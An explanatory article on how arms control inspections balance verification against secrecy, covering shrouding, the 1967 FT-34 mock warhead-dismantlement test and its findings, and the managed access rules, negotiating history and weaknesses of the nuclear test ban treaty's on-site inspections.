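# Managed access and shrouding: how on-site inspections protect secrets

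## Why inspectors are not shown everything

Managed access is the set of rules by which a party under inspection limits where inspectors go and what they see or measure, while still having to give them evidence that it keeps its commitments. Treaties need such rules because the objects they limit are often secret. Suppose a treaty lets a missile carry at most three warheads, and an inspector comes to a base to count them. The treaty entitles the inspector to learn the number of warheads, but not their shape. The owner fears that the length and taper of a warhead's shell would help a rival's engineers work out what is inside, so the base crew covers the warheads beforehand and the inspector counts the covered objects. Covering an object or display so that inspectors cannot see its sensitive features is called shrouding.

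The term "managed access" comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whose negotiators had to protect trade secrets as well as military ones. Other arms control agreements also limit what inspectors see. American and Soviet negotiators agreed to allow covers over warheads, and the treaty banning nuclear tests lets a state close off parts of an inspection area. Inspections of AI data centers will have to protect trained models and customers' data in a similar way.

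The inspected party is the state or company whose site it is, and the inspecting party is the state or international body that sends the team. An inspection mandate is a document setting out the inspection's purpose, its location and what the team may do. In a routine inspection, the team visits a declared site under a standing quota or schedule. For example, guidance for chemical companies from DESNZ (2016), the British energy department, explains that the state declares its plants each year and international inspectors visit some of them to check the declarations. A challenge inspection starts from a suspicion. Under the chemical convention, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member state can request one at any facility in another member state, declared or not. Secrets are harder to protect in a challenge inspection, because the site may have no connection with the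 treaty and its staff may have had little time to prepare.

An inspected party can limit where inspectors go, what they see, what they measure, and which records and samples leave the site. At the missile base, escorts lead the team along a fixed route to one bunker and keep it out of the workshop next door, while the cover limits what the team can see. The inspected party can limit measurement by allowing a tape measure but forbidding a radiation detector. A less drastic option is an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as yes or no. To limit the records that leave, the inspected party can have its own photographer take the pictures and let the team keep only those that both sides have looked at.

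### When a restriction is sound

A restriction is sound if it lets the inspector detect a violation without revealing a compliant party's secret. Let O be everything the inspector observes under the restriction. The probabilities of the possible values of O must differ between compliance and violation by enough for the inspector to notice. Among compliant parties, those probabilities must be the same whatever the secret is.

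Covering a missile's warheads can fail in two ways. If the crew puts one tarpaulin over the whole top of the missile, three warheads look the same as four, so the cover protects the design but also hides the violation. If the crew instead wraps each warhead in tight cloth, the inspector can count the warheads correctly but can also see the outline of each shell. A loose cover of standard size over each warhead better protects the design while still allowing a correct count, provided that two warheads cannot fit under one cover.

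Counting is a friendly case, because the number of warheads on a missile does not depend on their design. There is also no point in showing the inspector a dummy, since it would count against the limit like a real warhead. An agreement to destroy warheads reverses that incentive. A country could scrap dummies and keep the real weapons, so inspectors have to ask whether the object in front of them is genuine, and much of what makes it genuine is exactly what the owner wants to hide. (Verifying that a place holds no warheads at all is a different problem again, which UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) tried out at a storage site in March 2023. If the site really is empty, it contains no weapon whose design could leak.)

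### Field Test FT-34

In 1967 the United States tried out the hard case on its own weapons in Field Test FT-34. The test was the culmination of Project Cloud Gap, which the Department of Defense and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up in 1963 to test whether arms control measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The United States had offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000, with each side destroying nuclear weapons to obtain the material. FT-34 was a mock inspection of that destruction. The fullest account is the agency's final report, *Field Test FT-34 Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), which the agency largely declassified after a freedom-of-information request, according to von Hippel's *The 1969 ACDA Study on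 Warhead Development* (1990).

The test ran from June to October at four plants of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then made American nuclear weapons. Plant staff presented 72 weapons in four identical batches. Of the 72, 40 were real weapons due for retirement and 32 were fakes. The 26 inspectors, all but one of them serving officers, had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and worked mostly in teams of two or four. They toured the plants and examined the weapons. Staff then took the weapons apart out of sight. Afterwards, the inspectors watched the explosives burn, checked the scrap, and either analysed the recovered uranium and plutonium themselves or watched technicians do it.

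The organisers varied the teams' access to the weapons, and each level of access included the rights of the level below it. The figures for the weapon calls and the classified items come from the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The last column covers the whole exercise, including the plant tours and the scrap.

| Access level | What inspectors could do with a weapon | Fakes called fake | Real weapons called real | Classified items exposed |
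|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | View, measure and weigh the outside, with tape over markings and access doors | 3% | 85% | 34 |
| A2 | Look in through opened doors; use a Geiger counter | 40% | 90% | 41 |
| A3 | Take photographs; use neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 53% | 92% | 60 |
| A4 | Study X-ray plates | 62% | 95% | 112 |

For real and fake weapons combined, the share of correct calls rose from 48 percent at the lowest level to 80 percent at the highest. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) reproduces these figures in its history of such exercises. The combined figure overstates how well inspectors at the lowest level could tell real weapons from fake ones. Because 40 of the 72 weapons were real, an inspector who called every weapon real would have scored 56 percent. The rules also favored calling weapons real, because a team had to do so unless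 it could give a reason for doubt.

It is more useful to compare how often teams called a fake weapon fake with how often they called a real one fake. At A1 the rates were 3 percent for fakes and 15 percent for real weapons, so an accusation was more likely to be wrong than right. At A2 the rate for fakes was four times the rate for real weapons, and at A4 it was about twelve times. In terms of the first condition, a view of the taped exterior did not usefully distinguish an honest host from a cheating one. The final report describes many judgments at this level as mostly guesses.

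These rates do not carry over to other fakes, because the organisers had built each type to fail at a chosen level, or at none. One was a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium hung in foam plastic, which a Geiger counter and a look through the door should have exposed. An imitation artillery shell contained a bar that was half uranium-235 and half uranium-238, which the gamma spectrometer should have detected. A training version of a real bomb had a uranium cylinder bolted into steel ballast, which the X-ray should have revealed. The fourth type, made from a training warhead for the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, was supposed to pass at every level. Under this plan, the teams would have caught none of the fakes at A1, a quarter at A2, half at A3 and three quarters at A4. They caught more than planned at A2 and fewer at A4, where heavy shielding and overlapping parts made some X-ray plates hard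 to read. A host that put more work into its fakes could presumably have lowered all these detection rates.

Better-qualified people did no better. After the field work, five teams from the Commission's laboratories judged the same weapons on paper and caught 58 percent of the fakes with X-ray information. They judged every weapon correctly only at level A5, which the field test had not tried and which gave them complete access to the disassembly. Even then, some of them were only 99 percent sure that the real weapons would explode with full force.

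### What the inspectors learned about the weapons

Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission followed every inspection and listed each classified fact it exposed. Of the 34 items exposed at the lowest level, only two came from examining the weapons. Twenty-one came from walks through the plants, where inspectors could learn secrets even if every weapon was covered. Tools and fixtures showed the dimensions of the components they fitted. From empty shipping containers for pits, the cores of nuclear material in the warheads, inspectors could deduce the size of the pits and that some weapons used gas to boost the explosion. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis of it revealed another secret.

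The organisers curtained off unrelated work but did not otherwise try to conceal classified facts about the test weapons, because they wanted to find out what would leak. The count of 34 items therefore applies to an ordinary plant with ordinary tools. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built plant with universal tooling, clean floors, crushed scrap and blended uranium would expose one item at the lowest level. It still expected 59 with X-rays. Redesigning the building would protect most of the secrets exposed by the weapon's surroundings but almost none of those visible on the X-ray plates.

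Item counts are a crude measure. The totals include repeats of facts that came out at more than one plant; without the repeats, the lowest level exposed 33 items and the highest 60. The totals also give a radar frequency the same weight as the layout of a hydrogen bomb, so the organisers asked anonymous experts to score how valuable the information would be to a foreign state. The average score was 8.6 for A1, 18.1 for A2, 27.4 for A3, 97.2 for A4 and 445.2 for the untested A5. Going from A3 to A4 more than tripled the value of what leaked and raised the detection of fakes by nine percentage points.

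By these scores A2 looks like the best compromise, since most of the gain in detection came from opening the doors and allowing a Geiger counter. The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the secrets, disagreed. Its staff memorandum *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), written a month after the test, reported that a portable Geiger counter had already revealed "extremely sensitive weapon design information", above all about thermonuclear weapons. The outside experts had ranked the location of nuclear material as the least valuable kind of information on their list. So the second condition cannot be applied until somebody has decided what the secret is, and in 1967 people with access to the same weapons had not agreed on that.

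It is also hard to say what Soviet inspectors would have learned. The American officers noticed on average 56 percent of the classified items in front of them. They were not classification specialists, and fewer of them had worked on weapon design than the organisers had wanted, so a team of foreign weapon designers might have noticed far more. But the officers had taken a refresher course on American weapons beforehand, which no foreign team would get.

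### Measuring in the host's laboratory

In the last stage of the test, inspectors had to measure how much uranium-235 and plutonium the weapons had yielded, using laboratories that the host controlled. The host cheated on 187 of 504 operations on samples. Technicians swapped chemicals while inspectors watched, altered balances, and used a remote control to heat a different filament in the mass spectrometer from the one the inspectors had put in. The inspectors detected seven of these deceptions, mostly because equipment broke or laboratory staff made mistakes. In one case, a technician mentioned within earshot of the team that somebody had changed a part of the spectrometer the night before. Three professional scientists from the Oak Ridge plant then acted as inspectors and detected none of the 12 deceptions tried on them.

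The final report calls a detection rate of four percent "a substantial risk for the evader". That seems to overstate the risk, because the evasions became more effective as the test went on and the report itself describes the methods as relatively unsophisticated. Its recommendation that inspectors have complete control over the laboratory and its materials is more convincing.

That recommendation matters because the Atomic Energy Commission did not think fake weapons were the real problem. Its staff had considered the field test "of doubtful value" from the start. They saw no way to be sure a weapon was real without firing it. They also pointed out that the government had already decided this didn't matter, as long as the agreed amount of uranium and plutonium went to peaceful uses and both sides stopped producing more for weapons. On this view, inspectors could measure the uranium and plutonium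 without examining the warheads.

The argument avoids the conflict over weapon design, but it relies entirely on the stage where cheating had worked best. Specialists who met after the test agreed that a host could make the uranium-235 content of a sample look about 5 percent higher than it was. On a transfer of 60,000 kilograms, that would hide a shortfall of nearly 3,000 kilograms. The parties could at least narrow this gap without giving up a secret. The host can melt together uranium of different enrichments beforehand, so that no sample shows what a particular weapon contained, and the inspectors can then analyse the blend in their own laboratory. They would learn the amount of material, but not whether it came from weapons or a storeroom.

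FT-34's results were discouraging for agreements that do depend on the warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* reports that officials came to see verifying dismantlement by visual inspection, radiation detection or assay as a difficult and possibly insurmountable problem. But FT-34 did not include an information barrier, since its inspectors either read the instruments themselves or had no instruments.

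Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have since worked on a method in between, described in I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing*. Areg Danagoulian, who leads the work, says a plain radiation reading is not enough because a fake made of other materials could give off the same signature. His team instead sends a neutron beam through the warhead and physically encrypts the result, so that an inspector can tell whether two warheads match without learning what either contains. Mobility Engineering's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb* reports that the tests included checks that inspectors could not work backwards to the design. With this method, a host could no longer show one real warhead and then a row of fakes. The inspectors would still need a reason to trust the first warhead, such as having picked it themselves from a missile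 on active duty.

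## How the nuclear test ban treaty limits inspectors' access

The inspectors in FT-34 had to examine the objects whose design the host wanted to hide. In contrast, the sole purpose of an on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, is to clarify whether one has taken place and, as far as possible, to gather facts about who was responsible. The team searches an area for aftershocks, radioactive gas and soil, underground cavities and rubble. The inspected state may have a missile base in the same valley, but it can usually cover the missiles without covering the traces of an explosion. The treaty's access rules rely on this separation, so they are hardest to apply when the suspected explosion site is inside the missile base.

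The treaty is not in force, so no inspection has ever taken place under it. It can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. For now, the organisation that would run the inspections can only rehearse them. It is doing so in Namibia until 20 November 2026 with about 250 experts, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026).

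Inspectors would be the last resort, as Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, explained to Elena Chernenko in the interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. A worldwide network of monitoring stations can detect an explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT or more, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The ban also covers smaller explosions, which the stations may miss or record too faintly to identify. If talks with the suspected state do not settle the matter, the organisation's governing body can send a team of inspectors.

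The treaty's access rules are in paragraphs 57 to 60 of Article IV and in Part II of the Protocol, a long annex on procedure. The Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) includes the full treaty text as a schedule. *On-Site Inspections*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), is the United States government's paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the Protocol. It records how a state with many secrets to protect understood the rules.

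### From the request to the first day of work

Any member state can request an inspection of another. It must base the request on data from the monitoring network or on its own technical information, such as satellite images, and it must give the estimated place and time of the event. At least 30 members of the Executive Council, a committee of member states, must then vote in favor, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections. These penalties give states some protection against a rival that wants to use an inspection for spying.

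The organisation's Director-General issues the inspection mandate, which fixes the boundaries of the inspection area and lists the team's members, equipment and planned activities. The area must be in one piece, cover no more than 1,000 square kilometers and measure no more than 50 kilometers in any direction. The 50-kilometer limit excludes the American commentary's example of a strip one kilometer wide and a thousand long. The longest rectangle that covers the full 1,000 square kilometers measures roughly 45 by 22 kilometers.

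The team can have up to 40 people on the inspected state's territory, or more during drilling. None of them may be a national of the requesting or the inspected state. The requesting state can propose an observer, whom the inspected state should normally accept. If it refuses, the inspection report must record the refusal.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The Director-General passes the request to the suspected state and asks for an explanation |
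| 96 hours after the request | The Council decides |
| 6 days after the request | The team arrives, with at least 24 hours' notice |
| 72 hours after arrival | The team starts work in the inspection area |
| 25 days after approval | The team sends the Council a progress report |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless a majority of the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

The 60 days start when the Council approves the inspection, not when the team arrives. If the Council takes its full four days and everyone else uses all the time allowed, work begins nine days after the request, with 55 days left. With the longest possible extension, an inspection could last 130 days.

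The inspection has two phases, separated by the team's progress report. In the first, the team may look around, take photographs, measure radioactivity, collect samples and listen for aftershocks. After the report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members votes within 72 hours to stop it. In the second phase, the team may also send seismic waves into the ground to look for cavities and use ground-penetrating radar and magnetic and gravity surveys. Drilling for radioactive samples requires a separate majority vote in the Council. The phases follow paragraph 58 of Article IV, which says the team should start with the least intrusive methods wherever possible and go further only as needed. An innocent state may therefore be able to clear itself before the team surveys the ground beneath its bases.

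### The duty to give access and the right to refuse it

The Protocol's rules on managed access first give the inspection team a right of access to the inspection area (paragraph 86). Paragraph 87 requires the inspected state to provide that access in time for work to start within 72 hours of the team's arrival. Article IV of the treaty defines "access" as both bringing in people and equipment and carrying out inspection activities, so a state that admits the team but prevents it from using its instruments has restricted access.

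Paragraph 88 allows the inspected state to protect sensitive installations and locations. When it restricts access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the inspection mandate by supplying other evidence. A dispute over access to one place must not delay the inspectors' work elsewhere. The last part of the paragraph gives the state the final decision on any access, "taking into account its obligations".

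Article IV sets out the inspected state's obligations. Under paragraph 57, the state must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance and to enable the team to do its work. It may protect national security and confidential information unrelated to the purpose of the inspection, but it may not use these protections to conceal a violation. It must let the team move about the inspection area. Paragraph 59 adds a general duty to help, and paragraph 60 repeats the duty to offer alternative means of demonstrating compliance.

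Whether a refusal is lawful can depend on what is inside the closed area, which the inspectors cannot check. The treaty gives them no procedure for overriding the host on the spot. In the American commentary at FAS, the United States accepts that a host may occasionally have to keep inspectors out of a place altogether to protect its secrets, and states that the final decision rests with the inspected party. The inspectors' leverage comes from the host's duty to offer alternatives and from their own report.

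The treaty does not list acceptable alternative means, but other paragraphs suggest some. The state may hand over data from its own monitoring stations, explain what caused the suspicious event, or ask the team to document additional facts. It could let inspectors watch a building from outside while its own photographer films the interior. The usefulness of these alternatives depends on whether the inspectors can check the information. Records of a mining blast, for example, are fairly good evidence if stations outside the country recorded the same signal, but poor evidence otherwise.

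National law can also restrict access. Paragraph 57 lets a state providing access take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights, searches and seizures. Under Canada's act, whose sections are not in force either, inspectors may enter a place if the person who controls it consents. Otherwise a judge can issue a warrant, but only on reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has committed the crime of carrying out or assisting a nuclear explosion and that the place holds evidence of it. If a landowner refuses, the authorities therefore have to show much of what the inspectors came to find out before they can get a warrant. If inspectors were kept out, Canada would still have to look for other ways to demonstrate its compliance.

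### Covers, limited measurements and closed buildings

Paragraph 89 gives examples of what a state may do to protect its secrets anywhere in the inspection area. The simplest is to shroud sensitive displays, stores and equipment. Shrouding costs the inspectors little here. A tarpaulin over a missile launcher hides the launcher's design but does not affect an aftershock under the hill behind it. (It would matter if the covered object were itself evidence, for example a drilling rig or a rack of recording instruments next to a fresh shaft.)

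The state may also restrict radiation measurements to showing whether the types and energies of radiation relevant to the inspection are present. A gamma spectrometer sorts radiation by energy, and because each radioactive substance emits at characteristic energies, a full reading near a weapons store could reveal what the store contains. Under the restriction, inspectors would learn only whether radiation from substances that a nuclear explosion leaves behind was present. This is the idea of the information barrier, though the treaty does not use the term or specify any equipment. The state may likewise limit the collection or analysis of samples to determining whether relevant products are present.

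A yes-or-no answer protects more than a full spectrum but gives the inspectors less information. If the answer is no, and the inspectors trust the instrument and chose where to put it, they can move on. A yes may be ambiguous, because a reactor can release some of the same substances as an explosion. To tell the two apart, the team might need to know how much of each substance was present, which the state is entitled to withhold if it can claim that this detail is irrelevant. Whether the team could get it would depend largely on how the two sides had defined "relevant" before switching the instrument on.

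Under paragraphs 90 and 91, inspectors may not enter buildings until the inspection has passed its progress review, which can be as late as 28 days after the inspection is approved. Before then, they may only walk through a building to reach a mine, cavern or other excavation that they cannot get to any other way. The host chooses the route. Without this exception, a state could keep inspectors out of a test tunnel for almost half of a 60-day inspection by building a shed over the entrance.

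After the review, the team can enter a building if it "demonstrates credibly" to the inspected state that it needs to go inside and could not do the work from outside. The team leader has to name the building, the purpose, the number of inspectors and what they intend to do there. The two sides then negotiate the details. The state may impose restrictions or, "in exceptional cases and with reasonable justification", keep the inspectors out.

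### Restricted-access sites

Covers and locked buildings protect particular objects, but to protect larger secrets, such as a whole base, the state may close off land as restricted-access sites under paragraphs 92 to 96. Each site may cover up to four square kilometers, and together they may cover up to 50. Sites must be at least 20 meters apart and have clear boundaries that the inspection team can reach.

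A state needs at least 13 sites to use the whole allowance, because twelve sites of four square kilometers each cover 48, leaving two for a thirteenth. The allowance is the same for any size of inspection area, so its effect varies greatly. The planners of the Namibia exercise intended to use an area close to the 1,000-square-kilometer limit, according to Summers and Bramnik in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*. An earlier rehearsal in Hungary covered 382 square kilometers, according to the news site Scoop.

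| Inspection area (square kilometers) | Largest share the state may close | Ground left open (square kilometers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 950 |
| 382 | 13% | 332 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 |

A requesting state that knew fairly precisely where the suspicious event took place would naturally ask to inspect a small area. It would then have less ground to search, but the host could close a larger percentage of it. Asking for a bigger area would lower that percentage, but the host could still close just as much land around the suspicious spot.

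The host chooses which land to close, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what the inspectors lose. The five percent figure would be more reassuring if the closed land were a random sample of the area. A state that has carried out a secret test knows where it did so, and even in a full-size area it needs to close only the right few square kilometers. An innocent state has to spread its allowance over its real secrets, wherever they are.

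The limit of four square kilometers per site helps inspectors more than the overall limit of 50 square kilometers. Paragraph 94 lets the team place equipment and take other necessary steps right up to a site's boundary. In a square site of the maximum size, no point is more than one kilometer from the nearest edge, and in a circular one the center is about 1.1 kilometers away. If a state could close all 50 square kilometers as a single circle, the center would be four kilometers from the nearest instrument. The 20-meter gaps required between sites prevent this. A host could still place square sites side by side, leaving only about two percent of the ground open, but inspectors could take instruments along the lanes between them.

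How much this helps depends on the kind of evidence. Instruments around the edge could still locate aftershocks inside, because seismic waves cross the boundary. Radioactive gas might or might not drift out. Inspectors would have to go inside to take a soil sample from directly above the suspected explosion. Paragraph 95 also lets them look from the boundary at all open places within the site, which should reveal a crater or a drilling rig on flat ground, but not one behind a hill or inside a building.

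Under paragraph 93, the state must show the team leader the size, location and boundaries of a restricted site by the time the team seeks access to a place that includes part of it. As the commentary at FAS explains, a state may never have to reveal the location of its restricted sites if the inspectors do not try to go there. This protects an innocent state, because a map of 13 restricted sites would show its 13 most sensitive places. But the paragraph does not require the state to choose the sites in advance, so it could apparently wait to see where the team was heading and draw a boundary there.

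Under paragraph 96, the team must first make every reasonable effort to do its work from outside. If it credibly demonstrates that it cannot do so and that it needs to enter, "some members" of the team "shall be granted access" for specific tasks. The host may cover equipment inside, the group must be as small as possible, and the two sides negotiate the details.

Read literally, this wording is firmer than the rule for buildings. It does not repeat the right to refuse in exceptional cases, so a state that accepts the team's argument has to let somebody in. But the team must make its case to the inspected state, which can always reply that the argument is not credible and which keeps the final decision on any access under paragraph 88. In practice, the firmer wording probably makes a refusal harder to defend to the other member states.

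### Photographs, flights and samples

An inspector who stays outside the fence may still photograph something secret, and a soil sample can contain traces of work unrelated to any test. The Protocol therefore controls what the team takes away as well as where it goes. Under paragraph 61, the host may examine all photographs, measurements and samples. It may keep any photograph, or part of one, that shows a sensitive site unrelated to the inspection, along with the originals of all other photographs. The host may also insist that its own camera operator take the pictures the team asks for.

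The host may keep a disputed photograph on its own territory under joint seal, so that either side can later tell whether anyone has opened the package. This preserves the photograph in case the two sides agree to look at it again, but the inspectors leave without it. The rule does not specify who decides whether a sensitive site is unrelated to the inspection.

The team has a right to one overflight, lasting up to 12 hours, to get its bearings and choose where to search on the ground. On that flight, up to four inspectors may use binoculars, ordinary cameras, video cameras and position-finding equipment. The team may use more revealing instruments, such as infrared cameras and gamma spectrometers, only on additional flights, which require the host's consent. According to the American commentary, the rules were drafted narrowly because many states considered overflights sensitive.

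Under paragraph 75, the host may also restrict flights over sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection. It can set the altitude, limit the number of passes or the time spent hovering, and reduce the number of inspectors on board or the observations they make. In exceptional cases, and with reasonable justification, it can forbid flights over such a site. If the team believes a restriction may prevent it from fulfilling its mandate, the host must make every reasonable effort to provide another means of inspection. The host may supply the aircraft and crew.

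Paragraphs 97 to 100 give the team a right to collect and remove relevant samples, subject to all the access rules above. The team should analyse samples on site whenever possible, and the host's representatives may watch. It may send samples abroad only if it shows that it cannot do the necessary analysis on site. The host may keep a portion of every sample, take duplicates and ask for unused material back. On-site analysis reduces the risk that a foreign laboratory will learn more than the inspection requires. The host's own portion lets it challenge a result it believes is wrong.

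In FT-34 the host ran the laboratory and cheated there almost undetected. The test ban rules are better for the inspectors, who bring instruments that the organisation has certified and sealed, and the host helps with analysis only if they ask. At least two designated laboratories must analyse any samples sent abroad. These precautions protect a sample only once the inspectors have it, so they do not help if the host's soldiers collected it.

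### What happens when the state refuses

Suppose a team starts work on the fifth day after approval, and by the tenth day its seismometers have recorded a cluster of small aftershocks under a wooded hill where the army has a missile depot. The team leader asks to send six people up the hill to measure radioactivity and sample gas from the soil.

When the team asks to enter the depot, the host declares a restricted-access site of four square kilometers around it and presents a map of the boundary, which meets its deadline. The inspectors now have to try to work from outside, so they set up seismometers and air samplers along the fence and look into the open parts of the depot. Meanwhile, their colleagues continue to search the rest of the inspection area, since the dispute is not allowed to delay them.

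After a week the air samples show nothing unusual, but the aftershocks still come from a point 800 meters inside the fence. The team leader goes back to the host and argues that only soil gas from above that point could settle the question. She reduces her request to three inspectors, one afternoon and one sampling device that needs no drilling, and accepts that soldiers will cover the missiles and choose the path. If the host agrees, the inspectors can collect the gas without seeing a missile.

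The host refuses, invoking its right to the final decision under paragraph 88, and must now offer the team alternative means. It offers records from its own seismic stations, which it says show a collapse in an old mine, and soil that its soldiers will dig on the hill while inspectors watch from the fence. The records are useful because the team can compare them with data from the international network. The soil is much weaker evidence because the inspectors, watching from 800 meters away, cannot be sure where it came from or what else went into the bag. They could ask for a continuous video of the digging, or for the soldiers to push a certified sampling probe into the ground at coordinates the team names on the spot.

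On the 25th day the team sends its progress report to the Council. Unless a majority votes to stop the inspection, it continues, and the team can use active seismic surveys from the boundary to look for a cavity under the hill. The team can also propose drilling. According to the commentary at FAS, however, the managed access rules apply to drilling even after a majority of the Council has approved it, so the host could still keep the drill outside the fence.

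When the inspection ends, the two sides meet within 24 hours to review the preliminary findings. The team leader signs them, and the host state's representative countersigns to confirm having seen them, which does not imply agreement. The United States interprets the treaty to mean that these findings cannot include any judgment on whether the state has complied with it.

The host then has 48 hours to comment on the draft inspection report. It can identify information that it considers unrelated to the inspection and ask the Director-General not to circulate it outside the organisation's staff. The Director-General must accept proposed changes wherever possible and attach the host's comments. This protects details such as the number of launchers an inspector counted through a fence. The host should not be able to use this process to remove a refusal of access from the report, because the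 report must describe how far the host cooperated, how much access it gave and what alternative means it provided. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may attach their own observations.

All member states receive the report. It records that aftershocks came from under the depot, that the air outside contained nothing suspicious, and that the host kept the team away from the one place where a soil sample might have settled the matter. It also describes what the host offered instead, but does not reveal what is in the depot. The Council reviews the report and considers whether the host violated the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to an inspection. If the Council thinks more action is needed, it can recommend that the conference of all member states suspend the host's treaty rights or call for collective measures. In an urgent case, the Council itself can take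 the matter to the United Nations.

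## Disputes over the test ban rules and the exercises that tried them

The host of the missile depot could keep the inspectors out because the treaty's negotiators had left the final decision to the host. They met in Geneva from 1994 to 1996 and settled the question of inspections last. According to the Acronym Institute's history of the talks, *The Treaty Provisions*, diplomats spent the first two years on technical matters, such as the traces a secret explosion would leave, and did little to sound out governments' political positions until the final year.

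### Who wanted access and who wanted protection

The United States and most Western delegations wanted inspectors on site before short-lived evidence disappeared. They preferred a "red light" procedure, in which the treaty's staff could send a team to investigate a suspicious event unless a majority of the Executive Council voted to stop it. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and some non-aligned countries feared that rivals would use inspections to harass them or spy on their bases. They wanted a "green light" procedure, in which a team could go only if two-thirds or three-quarters of the Council approved. Russia and Israel worried most about protecting sensitive sites once inspectors arrived.

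Australia and Iran each submitted a complete draft treaty, and to many people's surprise the two drafts handled inspections in much the same way. Both divided an inspection into two phases. The first, with visual inspection, overflights and some monitoring, would go ahead unless a large majority of the Council objected. (Under Australia's draft, a request based only on a state's own intelligence would need a two-thirds vote in favor.) The second, more intrusive phase would always need two-thirds approval. The final treaty kept the two phases but made an inspection harder to start than to continue.

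The requirement of 30 votes to start an inspection came from a dispute between China and the United States. In May 1996 Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the talks, proposed a simple majority of the 51 members, or 26 votes. The United States thought even that was too strict but was willing to accept it. China argued that sending inspectors was a matter of substance, which under the treaty's general rule requires two-thirds, or 34 votes. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three-fifths. In August, after China made clear it would not sign otherwise, the United States agreed to 30, one vote short of three-fifths. Ramaker had already declared the negotiations over, so he listed the change as procedural, although it was the only substantive amendment to his June text.

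The two sides also disagreed about what evidence could support a request. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude satellite images and other national intelligence, which only a few countries can collect. For the Americans this was a "treaty breaker", because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had hinted that if such evidence were excluded, they would refuse to certify to the Senate that the treaty was verifiable. The final text allows any relevant technical information that a state has obtained in a way consistent with international law. Russia understood this to exclude espionage.

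The access rules look like a bargain between the same two camps. States with bases to protect gained the right to close land and make the final decision on entry. States that wanted effective inspections gained limits on the size of each restricted-access site, the right to work up to its edge, and a duty on the host to offer alternative means. The rule that keeps inspectors out of buildings until the progress review is consistent with the Australian and Iranian drafts, which allowed more intrusive work only after milder methods had failed. In the Acronym Institute's view, these rules did not meet all the Russian and Israeli concerns, and Israel has still not ratified the treaty.

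Israel, India and Pakistan also wanted the suspected state to have a chance to explain itself before the Council considered an inspection request. Other delegations feared that a cheating state would use the time to let evidence decay. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) traces this dispute to the treaty's statement that states "should, whenever possible" first try to clarify the matter among themselves. A state that skips this step must explain why in its request. Diplomats began drafting guidelines for such consultations in 2002 and shelved them a year later.

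### Can a state with the final say hide a test?

The American delegation had been right to worry about the Senate, which rejected the treaty in October 1999. Opponents argued then, as others have since, that a state with the final say over access can hide a test site, because it knows where the evidence is and can refuse to let inspectors go there.

The text supports this, since nobody can overrule the host during the inspection and the host may close more than enough land to surround one test shaft. The voting rule is another obstacle. Chalmers and Wingo cite the US National Academy of Sciences, which conceded that the Council might demand such strong evidence that it never called an inspection.

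Defenders of the rules can reply that a host may hide a place and still be under suspicion. The host still owes the inspectors alternative means, and the inspectors can look and measure from the boundary. They can also make their requests in stages, each less intrusive than the last, and report a refusal to every member state. Working from the boundary is the closest of these protections to a right that the host cannot bargain away, but the duty to offer alternative means requires only "every reasonable effort", and the host chooses what to offer. The reply therefore depends heavily on how much a refusal counts as evidence.

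Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, can show how much a refusal should raise suspicion. It multiplies the odds that a test occurred by the ratio of a guilty host's chance of refusing to an innocent host's. Suppose that after hearing about the aftershocks, governments put the probability of a test at 20 percent, or odds of one to four, and expect a guilty host to refuse 95 percent of the time. If an innocent host with a missile depot at the site would refuse half the time, the ratio is 1.9, and a refusal raises the probability of a test only to 32 percent. If an innocent host would refuse just 10 percent of the time, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability rises to 70 percent.

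The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why staged requests are useful. An innocent commander has good reason to turn away a large team with gamma spectrometers, but much less reason to turn away three people with a soil-gas probe who will walk past covered missiles on a path he has chosen. A guilty commander has to refuse both if the gas would give him away. Each concession by the team therefore makes the next refusal more incriminating. The method works less well against a state known for protecting its bases from everyone, since other governments would expect it to refuse even if it were innocent.

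Visits to Russian biological facilities in the 1990s give some idea of how refusing access affects suspicion. Russia had invited American and British officials after they questioned whether it was keeping the treaty banning biological weapons. Chalmers and Wingo recount that the hosts denied access arbitrarily, misrepresented research and contradicted their own explanations. The visits confirmed the American and British view that Moscow had broken the treaty after 1975. They did not establish whether Russia was still breaking it, and the hosts' behavior kept that suspicion alive.

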